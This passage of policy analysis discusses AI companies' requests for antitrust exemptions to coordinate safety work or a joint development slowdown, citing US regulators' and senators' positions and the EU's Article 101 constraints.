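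The companies have asked for more than a panel needs. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to let them slow development together. Yet in September OpenAI's policy chief said that its safety talks with Anthropic and Google needed no waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. These positions are consistent if safety talks are mostly legal already and a joint slowdown may not be. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption, because he thinks the companies want to keep out challengers.

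Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had at one stage secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill. But an American exemption would not bind the European Commission, so labs that sell in Europe would still have to design the panel to satisfy Article 101.
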